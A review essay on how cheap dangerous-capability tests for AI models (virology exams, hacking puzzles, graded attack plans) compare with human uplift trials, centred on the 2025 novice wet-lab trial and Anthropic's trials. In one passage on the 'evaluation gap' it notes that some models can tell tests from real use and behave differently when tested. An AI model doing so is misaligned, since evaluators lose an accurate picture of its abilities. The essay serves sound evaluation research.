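# Checking cheap AI danger tests against realistic evidence of harm

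## What a capability proxy is and what checking one involves

AI developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous abilities before release, especially the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They can hardly test for these directly. A realistic trial of weapon-making would be dangerous and could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. So evaluators use substitutes, called capability proxies, such as exam questions, hacking puzzles and harmless laboratory exercises. Companies and governments rely partly on proxy scores when they decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, so it matters whether the scores predict anything outside the test.

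In virology, for example, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of domain experts in 2025 on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. When they wrote, nobody knew whether such a model would help a beginner at a laboratory bench. Hands-on trials had been rare, and most were tiny or short. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) have since published a large one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

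### The terms

A *proxy* is a cheap, repeatable test whose score stands in for the ability to carry out a harmful task. The *threat task* is the harmful activity itself, such as growing a dangerous virus or breaking into a power company. Nobody can ethically run the threat task, so researchers check the proxy against a more realistic stand-in, called the *criterion*, such as a laboratory trial or an attack on a simulated network. *Fidelity* is how closely a test matches the people, tools, obstacles and goals of the threat task. *Predictive validity* is how well proxy scores predict results on the criterion.

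*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, computing power and practice that bring out a model's best performance. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) say that thorough elicitation takes many rounds of prompt-writing, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model work in steps (scaffolding), and further training on the task. An evaluator who does too little of this can mistake a capable model for a weak one.

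*Uplift* is how much better people perform with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. Usage varies: *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison at all. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn uplift into a ratio,

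U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it),

so that 1 means no help and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, and they treat that as a flag for a new capability. The ratio is easy to read but it hides the starting point. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give U = 2, and they are very different facts about the world.

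### Reliable, realistic and predictive

A test is reliable if the same model gets about the same score on a rerun, so evaluators can check reliability by running the test twice. Predictive validity is how well the score predicts some other result, so checking it requires evidence from outside the test. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that, in tests of common sense, fixing a dataset's errors improves its internal quality but does not show that its scores track any outside result.

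For example, a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis performed strongly in internal validation, but in practice it missed 67% of cases and raised false alarms for 18% of patients. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) lists it among deployments in which a convenient measure had replaced the outcome people cared about. The model also looked realistic, because it dealt entirely with patients and sepsis, but looking realistic is only a reason to hope that a test predicts something.

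How much evidence a score needs depends on the claim it is used to support, a principle that *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) takes from recent work on measurement. A virology score needs little other evidence to support the claim that a model answers virology questions well, but claiming that the model would help a novice grow a virus requires evidence about novices.

Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They give several causes. Test questions may have appeared in a model's training data, which inflates its score. Multiple-choice formats let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Some models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested. Tests also reach saturation, meaning that most strong models score near the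 top and the test no longer separates them.

Two of the studies they cite are closely relevant to danger tests. In one, researchers trained models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more dependable models. The other found that a model's accuracy working alone does not reliably predict how well people do when they work with it, which makes it harder to infer uplift from an exam score. Both studies concern ordinary uses of AI, so they show that scores can fail as predictors, but not how large the errors in danger tests are or whether those tests overstate or understate the danger.

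### From question sets to observed misuse

Tests of dangerous ability range from cheap and artificial to expensive and lifelike.

Question sets are the cheapest capability proxies, and they measure knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which reports a recent model's results on the Virology Capabilities Test, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from end to end. The results cover only part of that knowledge, because the evaluators used only the text questions and left out the 172 of 279 that need images.

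Short agent tasks test a model as an agent, meaning that it works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. The standard example is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a hacking puzzle in which the solver must recover a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. Scoring is automatic because the agent either finds the string or does not. But whoever set the puzzle has guaranteed that the system has a flaw and that a solver can find it, and real targets have no such guarantee.

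Long agent tasks also require an agent to plan, keep track of progress and recover from mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that agents in 2025 often lost their place in long tasks, and that a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent. Long hacking tasks often take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where an agent can safely attempt a multi-step attack. A range still lacks a real organisation behind the network and, usually, a human attacker working alongside the agent.

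In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and adapt their approach to the model, which can expose weaknesses that fixed tests would miss. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears, and rarely establish what the same person could have done with a search engine. Finding nothing is also weak evidence that the model is safe, because the result depends on the red team's members, their instructions and the tools they let the model use.

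Human uplift trials supply the missing baseline by randomly assigning people to work with or without the AI system and comparing the results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends them most where other proxies give little idea of how much a model would help different attackers. Yet the participants are volunteers with harmless goals. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and split the work into separate exercises. Goemans and colleagues add that study participants may lack the motivation and practical constraints of real attackers. They also note that a skilled attacker can build an agent on top of the model, which may achieve more than the attacker could by chatting. A trial that uses only a chat window misses this possibility, so it does not make automated tests redundant, even where it costs far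 more.

Observed misuse involves real criminals and real targets, so it is more realistic than any test. But the evidence arrives after the release decision and covers only the misuse that somebody notices. Bengio and colleagues say that incident reports rarely allow confident attribution to AI. Developers can't monitor attackers who run downloadable models on their own machines. And if a model has caused no known harm, the reason may be its safeguards or a lack of interested criminals rather than a lack of ability.

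### The inability argument

Developers mostly use proxy scores in an *inability argument*: the model is safe because it is not capable of causing the harm, even with every safeguard removed. The premises below are simplified from *Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to justifying the safety of AI systems.

1. The evaluators have identified strategies by which users, or the model itself, could cause the harm if nobody restricted the model.
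2. A model that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot carry out those strategies.
3. The model cannot do the proxy tasks, even after further training on them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, whatever it learns and however people modify it.
6. The evaluators are good enough at finding harmful strategies to compete with real users and with the model.

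These premises imply that the model cannot cause the harm. A test result is evidence only about premise 3. Premise 2, that a model which fails the proxy will also fail at the threat task, is an empirical claim that more testing on the proxy cannot support.

A model's failure on a proxy test rules out the dangerous capability only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Declare and Justify*. This condition is hard to meet, because a single unanticipated route to the harm breaks the inference. Goemans and colleagues require only that performance on a proxy task correlate with the dangerous capability, which is a weaker condition. Even if models with higher virology scores generally give better help with lab work, a new model might score badly because it doesn't know most of virology, yet happen to know the few things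 that a particular attacker lacks.

The threshold on a proxy test needs evidence too. One illustrative proxy in *Safety Cases* is whether a model can answer more than half of a set of questions related to bioweapon development, but the argument doesn't show that a model scoring 49% is safe. Goemans and colleagues treat the choice of tasks and threshold as two separate claims. A developer should back each with expert judgement or, better, with experiments on how people of different skill levels perform unaided. Vaccaro and colleagues want a proxy to account for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks, in data not used to fit the relation, before anyone applies it more widely. That seems a modest bar, and applying the proxy to the dangerous task would still mean extrapolating from safe ones.

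A high score on the proxy means developers can no longer use the result to argue that the model is incapable of the threat task. It does not prove that the model is dangerous, because the argument's premises don't imply that success at the proxy guarantees success at the threat task. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

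### Two ways to be wrong

A proxy overstates danger when a model scores well but gives little real help, and understates it when a model scores badly but would help a great deal. The direction of the error depends largely on what the test leaves out. Scores run too high if the test omits obstacles and too low if it omits sources of help.

This is why proxies can err in opposite directions in biology and in hacking. A written biology test can overstate danger because it omits sterile technique, steady hands and the purchase of materials. It also doesn't test a novice's ability to use the model. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Hacking already takes place on a computer, so a test of it leaves out fewer physical obstacles. An automated hacking test may understate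 danger because it omits a person who could get the agent past a snag that any human would find trivial. Weak elicitation can also make a model look less capable, and outside testers with better scaffolding have reportedly found more hacking ability in some models than tests before release had measured. There are exceptions in both fields. A model that has seen the puzzles in training will look like a better hacker than it is, and a biology trial can understate danger if its participants are poor at using AI.

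The criterion can also mislead, especially when it is a small trial with people. Interpreting such a trial requires three statistical terms. The *risk ratio* is the success rate in the group with AI divided by the success rate in the group without it. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Hong and colleagues' main result was a risk ratio of 0.79 with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which rules out a fivefold improvement but not a doubling.

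Researchers disagree about how to balance the two errors. Vaccaro and colleagues hold that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, and ask for 95% power while accepting the customary 5% rate of false positives. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a much stricter false-positive rate of 0.5% for novel causal claims. With a fixed number of participants, a stricter rate means more missed effects. The stricter rate makes sense for a claim that AI improves people's work, but looks like a poor fit for a study meant to catch a danger. False alarms also do harm, since the capabilities that worry biosecurity experts are useful in medical research too.

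Any comparison of a proxy with a criterion therefore has to answer four questions:

1. How did the model score on the proxy?
2. What happened on the criterion?
3. Were the models and the elicitation the same in both?
4. Did the proxy overstate the danger or understate it?

How reliably the last question can be answered depends on how closely the models and elicitation match. If the exam score comes from a new model with good tools and the trial used an older one through a chat window, the gap between the results may have nothing to do with the exam. Exact matches are hard to get because a large trial takes months to plan and run, and developers release new models in the meantime.

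## Virology test scores and the 2025 wet-lab trial with novices

By mid-2025 the strongest AI models outscored human experts on most of the biology tests that developers used to look for dangerous ability. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that the experts answered questions in their own specialties, which made them harder to beat.

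The 94% is the share of virologists whom the model outscored. A model can outscore nearly everyone on a hard exam and still get many answers wrong.

As METR points out, developers could no longer cite poor results on most of these tests as evidence against a serious risk. Finding out what the high scores meant for beginners required testing beginners in a laboratory.

### Eight weeks at the bench

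Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. All participants earned an hourly wage plus a bonus for completing the protocol, and all took a four-hour class on using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a total of 156 hours.

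The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including o3, and could switch between them. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block some biology questions. The team had chosen these three companies' models for their high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and two other biology tests, including one on molecular cloning. The team blocked AI tools for the internet group, both on the laptops and the network. Four people in that group later reported some AI use anyway, but excluding them does not change the conclusions.

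The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together they imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, and the primary outcome was the share of each group that completed all three. Participants got safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

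The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Two coordinators collected the samples under code numbers and mixed the groups together before any measurements were made. The team registered its design before the trial began and its analysis plan before it learned who was in which group. It lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but it still did not know who was in which group, so it could not have used the change to favour one side. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was among the funders and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

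### What the two groups achieved

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks.

| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

The primary result shows no sign of uplift (P = 0.759). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

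Of the individual tasks, cell culture showed the strongest evidence that AI helped, with a P value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, with 79.7% of the AI group succeeding against 62.5% of the other group, and the P value fell to 0.025. That lower P value should be treated with caution, because the analysis drops people after random assignment and the team tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. Still, the AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and with fewer attempts, so AI probably did help with this task.

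Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also pooled all five in one statistical model. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. It assumes that AI has similar effects across the tasks, so data from tasks with many successes inform the estimates for tasks with few. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI is 1.42 times the rate without it. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The team chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, and the 1.42 applies to a single task rather than the whole sequence.

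The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group had a larger share of people reaching 21 of those steps. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people must pass the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones, so an early lead carries forward. An analysis that accounts for this ordering puts the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

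### How much the trial could have detected

The trial's designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, which would have given the trial 90% power with 75 people per group. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that this makes the primary result fragile. Participants had to succeed at three tasks in turn, so the three probabilities multiply, and when only about 6% of people finish, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's.

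Hong and colleagues put the loss of power in terms of an odds ratio. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. Starting from the internet group's 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 works out as follows:

- odds without AI = 0.066 / 0.934 = 0.071
- odds with AI = 2 × 0.071 = 0.141
- success rate with AI = 0.141 / 1.141 = 12.4%

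That would mean nine or ten successes in the AI group rather than the five otherwise expected. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of this size. For an odds ratio of 3, which corresponds to a success rate of about 17%, the chance was 73%. The original plan was to detect an effect equivalent to an odds ratio of about 2.9, and the trial had roughly a one in four chance of missing even that.

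### What forecasters had expected

Like the trial's designers, forecasters also expected more success than the trial found. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. The survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, covered 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The forecast for the AI group was about five times the true figure.

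Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% without AI and 16% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and biosecurity experts fell in between. The virologists seem to have erred mostly by overestimating how many untrained people would succeed without AI. Their medians also imply a smaller proportional benefit from AI (about 1.3 times) than the superforecasters' medians do (2 times), although dividing one median by another is crude. There were only 17 virologists, but knowing virology does not appear to have helped them much in judging how hard a novice would find the work.

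These forecasts are the closest thing to a written prediction of how much the 2025 models would help novices. The respondents presumably drew on everything they knew, not only test scores, so it would be unfair to blame the tests for the whole error.

The survey also asked respondents for the probability that in 2028 a disease outbreak of human origin, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

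That is a small response to a large surprise, but I think a defensible response would be similar. An outbreak can start with a laboratory accident that doesn't involve chatbots, and a deliberate attack needs a willing attacker and many steps that the trial left out.

The respondents did treat laboratory results as relevant. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which AI raised the success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

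### Why the exam and the laboratory disagreed

The gap between the models' scores and the novices' results has several possible explanations. Which one is right matters because it affects whether we should expect better models to close the gap.

The most familiar explanation is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to keep a sample sterile or recognize unhealthy cells. A model can do well on written questions and still be unable to pass this knowledge on through text. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, as you would expect if they needed to watch somebody do the work. Trained scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found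 that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the lab. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person, but its ten participants were too few to settle the question.

The trial's results on individual tasks do not fit this explanation well. Its designers expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye. Yet more than half of the internet group completed it without a teacher, and it was the task where AI seemed to help most. The AI group fell behind only in molecular cloning, which begins with a design problem that people can solve at a computer.

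In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, objected to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They sort laboratory skills by how long people need to learn them. Manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, adapting one to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that misuse need not involve the skills that take longest to learn, so inexperience would be a weak protection. As evidence that people can learn the basics, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM bioengineering competition each year.

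Most of those students had teachers. The trial gives some idea of how novices do without them, since about one participant in 17 had completed the core tasks after 156 hours. But the trial lasted eight weeks, which is near the bottom of the range that Jia and colleagues allow for learning to carry out a procedure, so it hardly refutes them. A six-month trial might produce quite different results.

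Participants may also have been bad at getting help from the models. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask about a problem with a cell culture. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) found a similar problem in medicine. Models working alone identified the patient's condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Standard medical benchmarks did not predict this failure. Trials on paper, such as the one by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), can isolate this difficulty in biology because they involve no lab work.

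The wet-lab trial provides mixed evidence of poor elicitation. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as an argument against any simple link between use and success. But heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73), an estimate too imprecise to rule out such a link. Some participants might also have used the models heavily because they were stuck, which would hide a benefit. METR adds that outsiders can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, and a trial that starts soon after the model's release will miss those tools.

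Beginners may also lack the expertise that questions in the Virology Capabilities Test assume. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why AI has appeared to help trained researchers more than it helped the novices in their trial. If they are right, the test could be a fair guide to how much AI would help experts but a poor one for beginners. The trial included no experts, so it cannot check this explanation.

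Newer tests are somewhat closer to the messiness of real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. It responds to the concern that tests built from published charts and images miss the ambiguity of everyday results. The benchmark still doesn't involve novices, so agents could score higher on it while the novices they assist have the same trouble in the lab.

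### Bad advice, and a recount

A simpler explanation is that the models were often wrong. Hong and colleagues found that, in molecular cloning, the models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended incorrect materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. The models' errors weaken the case for the exams, because the team had picked these models partly for their scores on a test about cloning.

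In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans revisited the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. SecureBio has some stake in the answer because the lead author of the Virology Capabilities Test works there, but the notebooks are a good source whoever reads them. The analysts focused on choosing the right pieces of DNA from a stock and a suitable method for joining them, a part of molecular cloning that needs no manual skill.

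Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 people went on to succeed. On those figures the success rate at the bench was 12 in 56, or 21%, and lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, with the correct ones among them, and had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted according to what each person used in their last attempt:

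- 60 people requested materials
- 27 of them used the wrong pieces of DNA
- 4 more used the right pieces with an unsuitable method
- 60 − 27 − 4 = 29 people had a plan that could have worked

Success at the bench could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%. This is best read as an upper limit, because some of those with a bad plan would have failed at the bench even with a good one, and people who plan well are probably also more careful at the bench.

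In the recount, both planning and lab work contributed to the failures. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked however well they carried it out. If all 60 had started from a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, and 35 would still have failed. Good advice might have doubled the success rate in cloning, but the task would still have been difficult.

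These counts cover only the AI group, so they do not show whether people with only the internet planned any better. They are also unrelated to the low success rate in virus production. Some plans may have been bad because the novice did not give the model the relevant sequences to choose from. Even so, the recount weakens the claim that the exams were misleading only because they left out manual skill. Choosing pieces of DNA is done on a computer, and a written test can cover it. Before the novices picked up any equipment, they were already getting less help from the models than the scores had suggested.

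Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several serious mistakes that mid-2025 models made, and give much more reliable answers to badly written prompts. They infer that a new trial with current models could find greater uplift. That inference is reasonable, but better advice is only a proxy for uplift until novices have acted on it in a laboratory.

### One result for a cluster of high scores

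The models in the trial varied very little in test score, which makes it hard to judge whether scores predict how much a model helps novices. The team had chosen models that scored well, and participants mixed them freely, so successes can't be attributed to particular models. The trial therefore provides effectively one data point. Testing whether higher-scoring models help novices more would require at least one more, such as a third group using a much weaker model. METR considers adding a model straightforward once a team has recruited its participants.

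The trial does bear on a cruder inference, that a model which outscores nearly every virologist will greatly help a beginner in a virology laboratory. That inference was wrong for volunteers using mid-2025 models over eight weeks, and the exam overstated the danger, though by how much is uncertain. A ratio of 2.62, the upper end of both the primary and pooled estimates, would raise the internet group's 6.6% to about 17%. A developer arguing that a model provides no meaningful help could not dismiss an increase of that size.

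The result also does not carry over easily to other people. METR stresses that the trial addressed a single threat, the novice who wants to do unfamiliar laboratory work, and that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run. Even among the novices, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. The average over 77 volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to the unusually capable people whom biosecurity experts worry about.

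Active Site has committed to repeating the trial, and METR would like to see such trials about twice a year, but no repeat had appeared by early December 2026. In their second round of answers to Parry and colleagues, forecasters gave a median of 7% for the AI group's success in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one, which would be hardly any progress. They made those forecasts before the recount of the notebooks and before anyone had shown that newer models avoid some of the errors that spoiled the novices' plans.

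## Biology question sets and expert-graded attack plans, with and without AI help

Some studies fall between an exam for models and a laboratory trial. People answer difficult questions or write plans, some with an AI model and some with only the internet, and the researchers grade the work. These studies cost much less than an eight-week laboratory trial, and they test the user as well as the model. Their results are harder to interpret because nobody tests whether the plans would work.

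### Novices answering expert questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. The sets included the Virology Capabilities Test, similar tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, and two longer exercises in design and programming. Participants with AI could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and several other models, with their normal safeguards on.

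Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the short questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one longer task, either with or without AI. The results on the short questions therefore come from only ten people, though each worked through several sets.

The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, so the difference in accuracy is somewhat smaller. Starting from the 5% accuracy of novices without AI:

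- odds without AI = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053
- odds with AI = 4.16 × 0.053 = 0.219
- accuracy with AI = 0.219 / 1.219 = 18%

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI answered just over 17% of the questions correctly, about three and a half times the accuracy without AI. That is a large gain, but the novices still got more than four in five answers wrong.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets that have expert results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. On the molecular biology test, experts scored higher, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with AI. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so some of the novices' lead may come from having more time.

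AI did not help on one of the longer virology exercises, where the group with AI scored 53.4% and the group without it scored 58.2%. Uplift depends on what the comparison group already has, and the researchers had given all participants the published paper the exercise was based on. This probably removed much of what a model could have contributed. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

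### When the model does better alone

On most of the sets, the best model working alone outscored the novices who used models. It scored 49.2% to the novices' 25.3% on the molecular biology test, and 60.5% to their 42.2% on LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about laboratory research.

Participants had no easy way of knowing which model was best, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Most also tried to check the models' answers. Checking is usually a good habit, but novices will sometimes reject a correct answer from a model that is more accurate than they are. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

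A model's own score does not measure uplift, and no standard ratio converts one into the other. Novices reached 51% of the best model's score on the molecular biology test and 70% on LAB-Bench. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they reached 132%. The last figure is doubtful because a few participants found the questions posted online and the researchers stopped collecting data early.

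A model's solo score shows roughly what a user could achieve by trusting the model completely. Novices may learn to do this, and a skilled attacker could build an agent that needs little human input. For a developer mainly worried about missing a danger, the solo score may therefore be the more cautious choice for paper tasks, even though it overstates what today's volunteers achieve.

### Early trials of attack plans

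An attack plan has no answer key, so researchers ask specialists to grade it. RAND and OpenAI both published studies of this kind in 2024.

In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 participants, ranging from novices to experts, plan hypothetical attacks. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models were public versions with safeguards on, and refusals hindered participants, so the results could not show how much the same models would have helped without safeguards.

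OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students, and compared participants who had only the internet with those who also had GPT-4. It supplied research versions of the model with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 higher and students 0.25 higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 is now a very old model, so these results provide little evidence about present danger. The method is still relevant, since later trials also use internet-only control groups and expert graders.

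### Anthropic's trials

Since 2025 much of the published evidence has come from Anthropic, which reports its trials in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an early trial in which groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The gain from using Claude was large enough to contribute to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model concluded that the company could not rule out serious help to people with basic technical training.

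Anthropic also ran trials with better-trained people on a harder task. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons, had to write a complete laboratory protocol for making a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, which includes 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, twelve biologists used that model, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. The participants had 16 hours over three days, and the models had no safeguards. Protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. The system card describes the Mythos Preview protocols as significantly better than those of the internet group. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best had two critical failures.

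The card gives the average rubric scores only in a chart. One published reading of the chart gives 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, an uplift of 0.64 / 0.37 = 1.7. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives 0.27 for a control group, which would make the uplift 2.4. The trial's results also include an older control group, so the two control scores may come from different groups. The newer control group had only six people, so the ratio would be imprecise in any case.

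Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols as an agent, without a human participant. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the protocols biologists wrote with the same model. This fits the pattern in Zhang and colleagues' question sets, though the users in Anthropic's test had PhDs in biology.

Anthropic changed its threshold for concern during this series. For the Opus 4.5 trial, it preregistered that an average below 4.5 critical failures (25% of 18) would be an important sign of growing ability. The Opus 4.6 card lowered the figure to 1.8 (10%), which Anthropic considered more representative of the obstacles people meet when turning a protocol into laboratory work. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have crossed the old threshold. The lower threshold is reasonable, since a protocol with four fatal errors does not work. But Anthropic cites expert advice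 for the change rather than laboratory results, and the cards don't show how often a protocol with one critical failure, or none, works in practice.

In one of the more open-ended trials, ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview, again without safeguards, to write detailed scenarios for a biological catastrophe. Outside experts judged that no plan had both benefited greatly from the model's help and was likely to succeed. They rated the results as similar to those from earlier models, although Mythos Preview did better than its predecessor on another graded task.

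Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports a version of the scenario trial with five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps. The card describes no control group for either scenario trial, so the trials show how good the plans were but not how much the model improved them. In a separate chemistry trial with controls, seven chemists with PhDs used Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. The card reports significant uplift, though three people is a small control group.

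### Do the scores rise together?

If question sets predict how much a model helps people plan, people in the graded trials should write better plans with higher-scoring models. Both sets of results have been published for three of Anthropic's models. The design task in the table is an automated test in which the model works alone to plan how to obtain a virus.

| Model | Virology Capabilities Test | Design task | Critical failures in the human trial | Days allowed |
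|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.477 | 0.845 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.483 | 0.79 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview | 0.574 | 0.81 | 4.3 | 3 |

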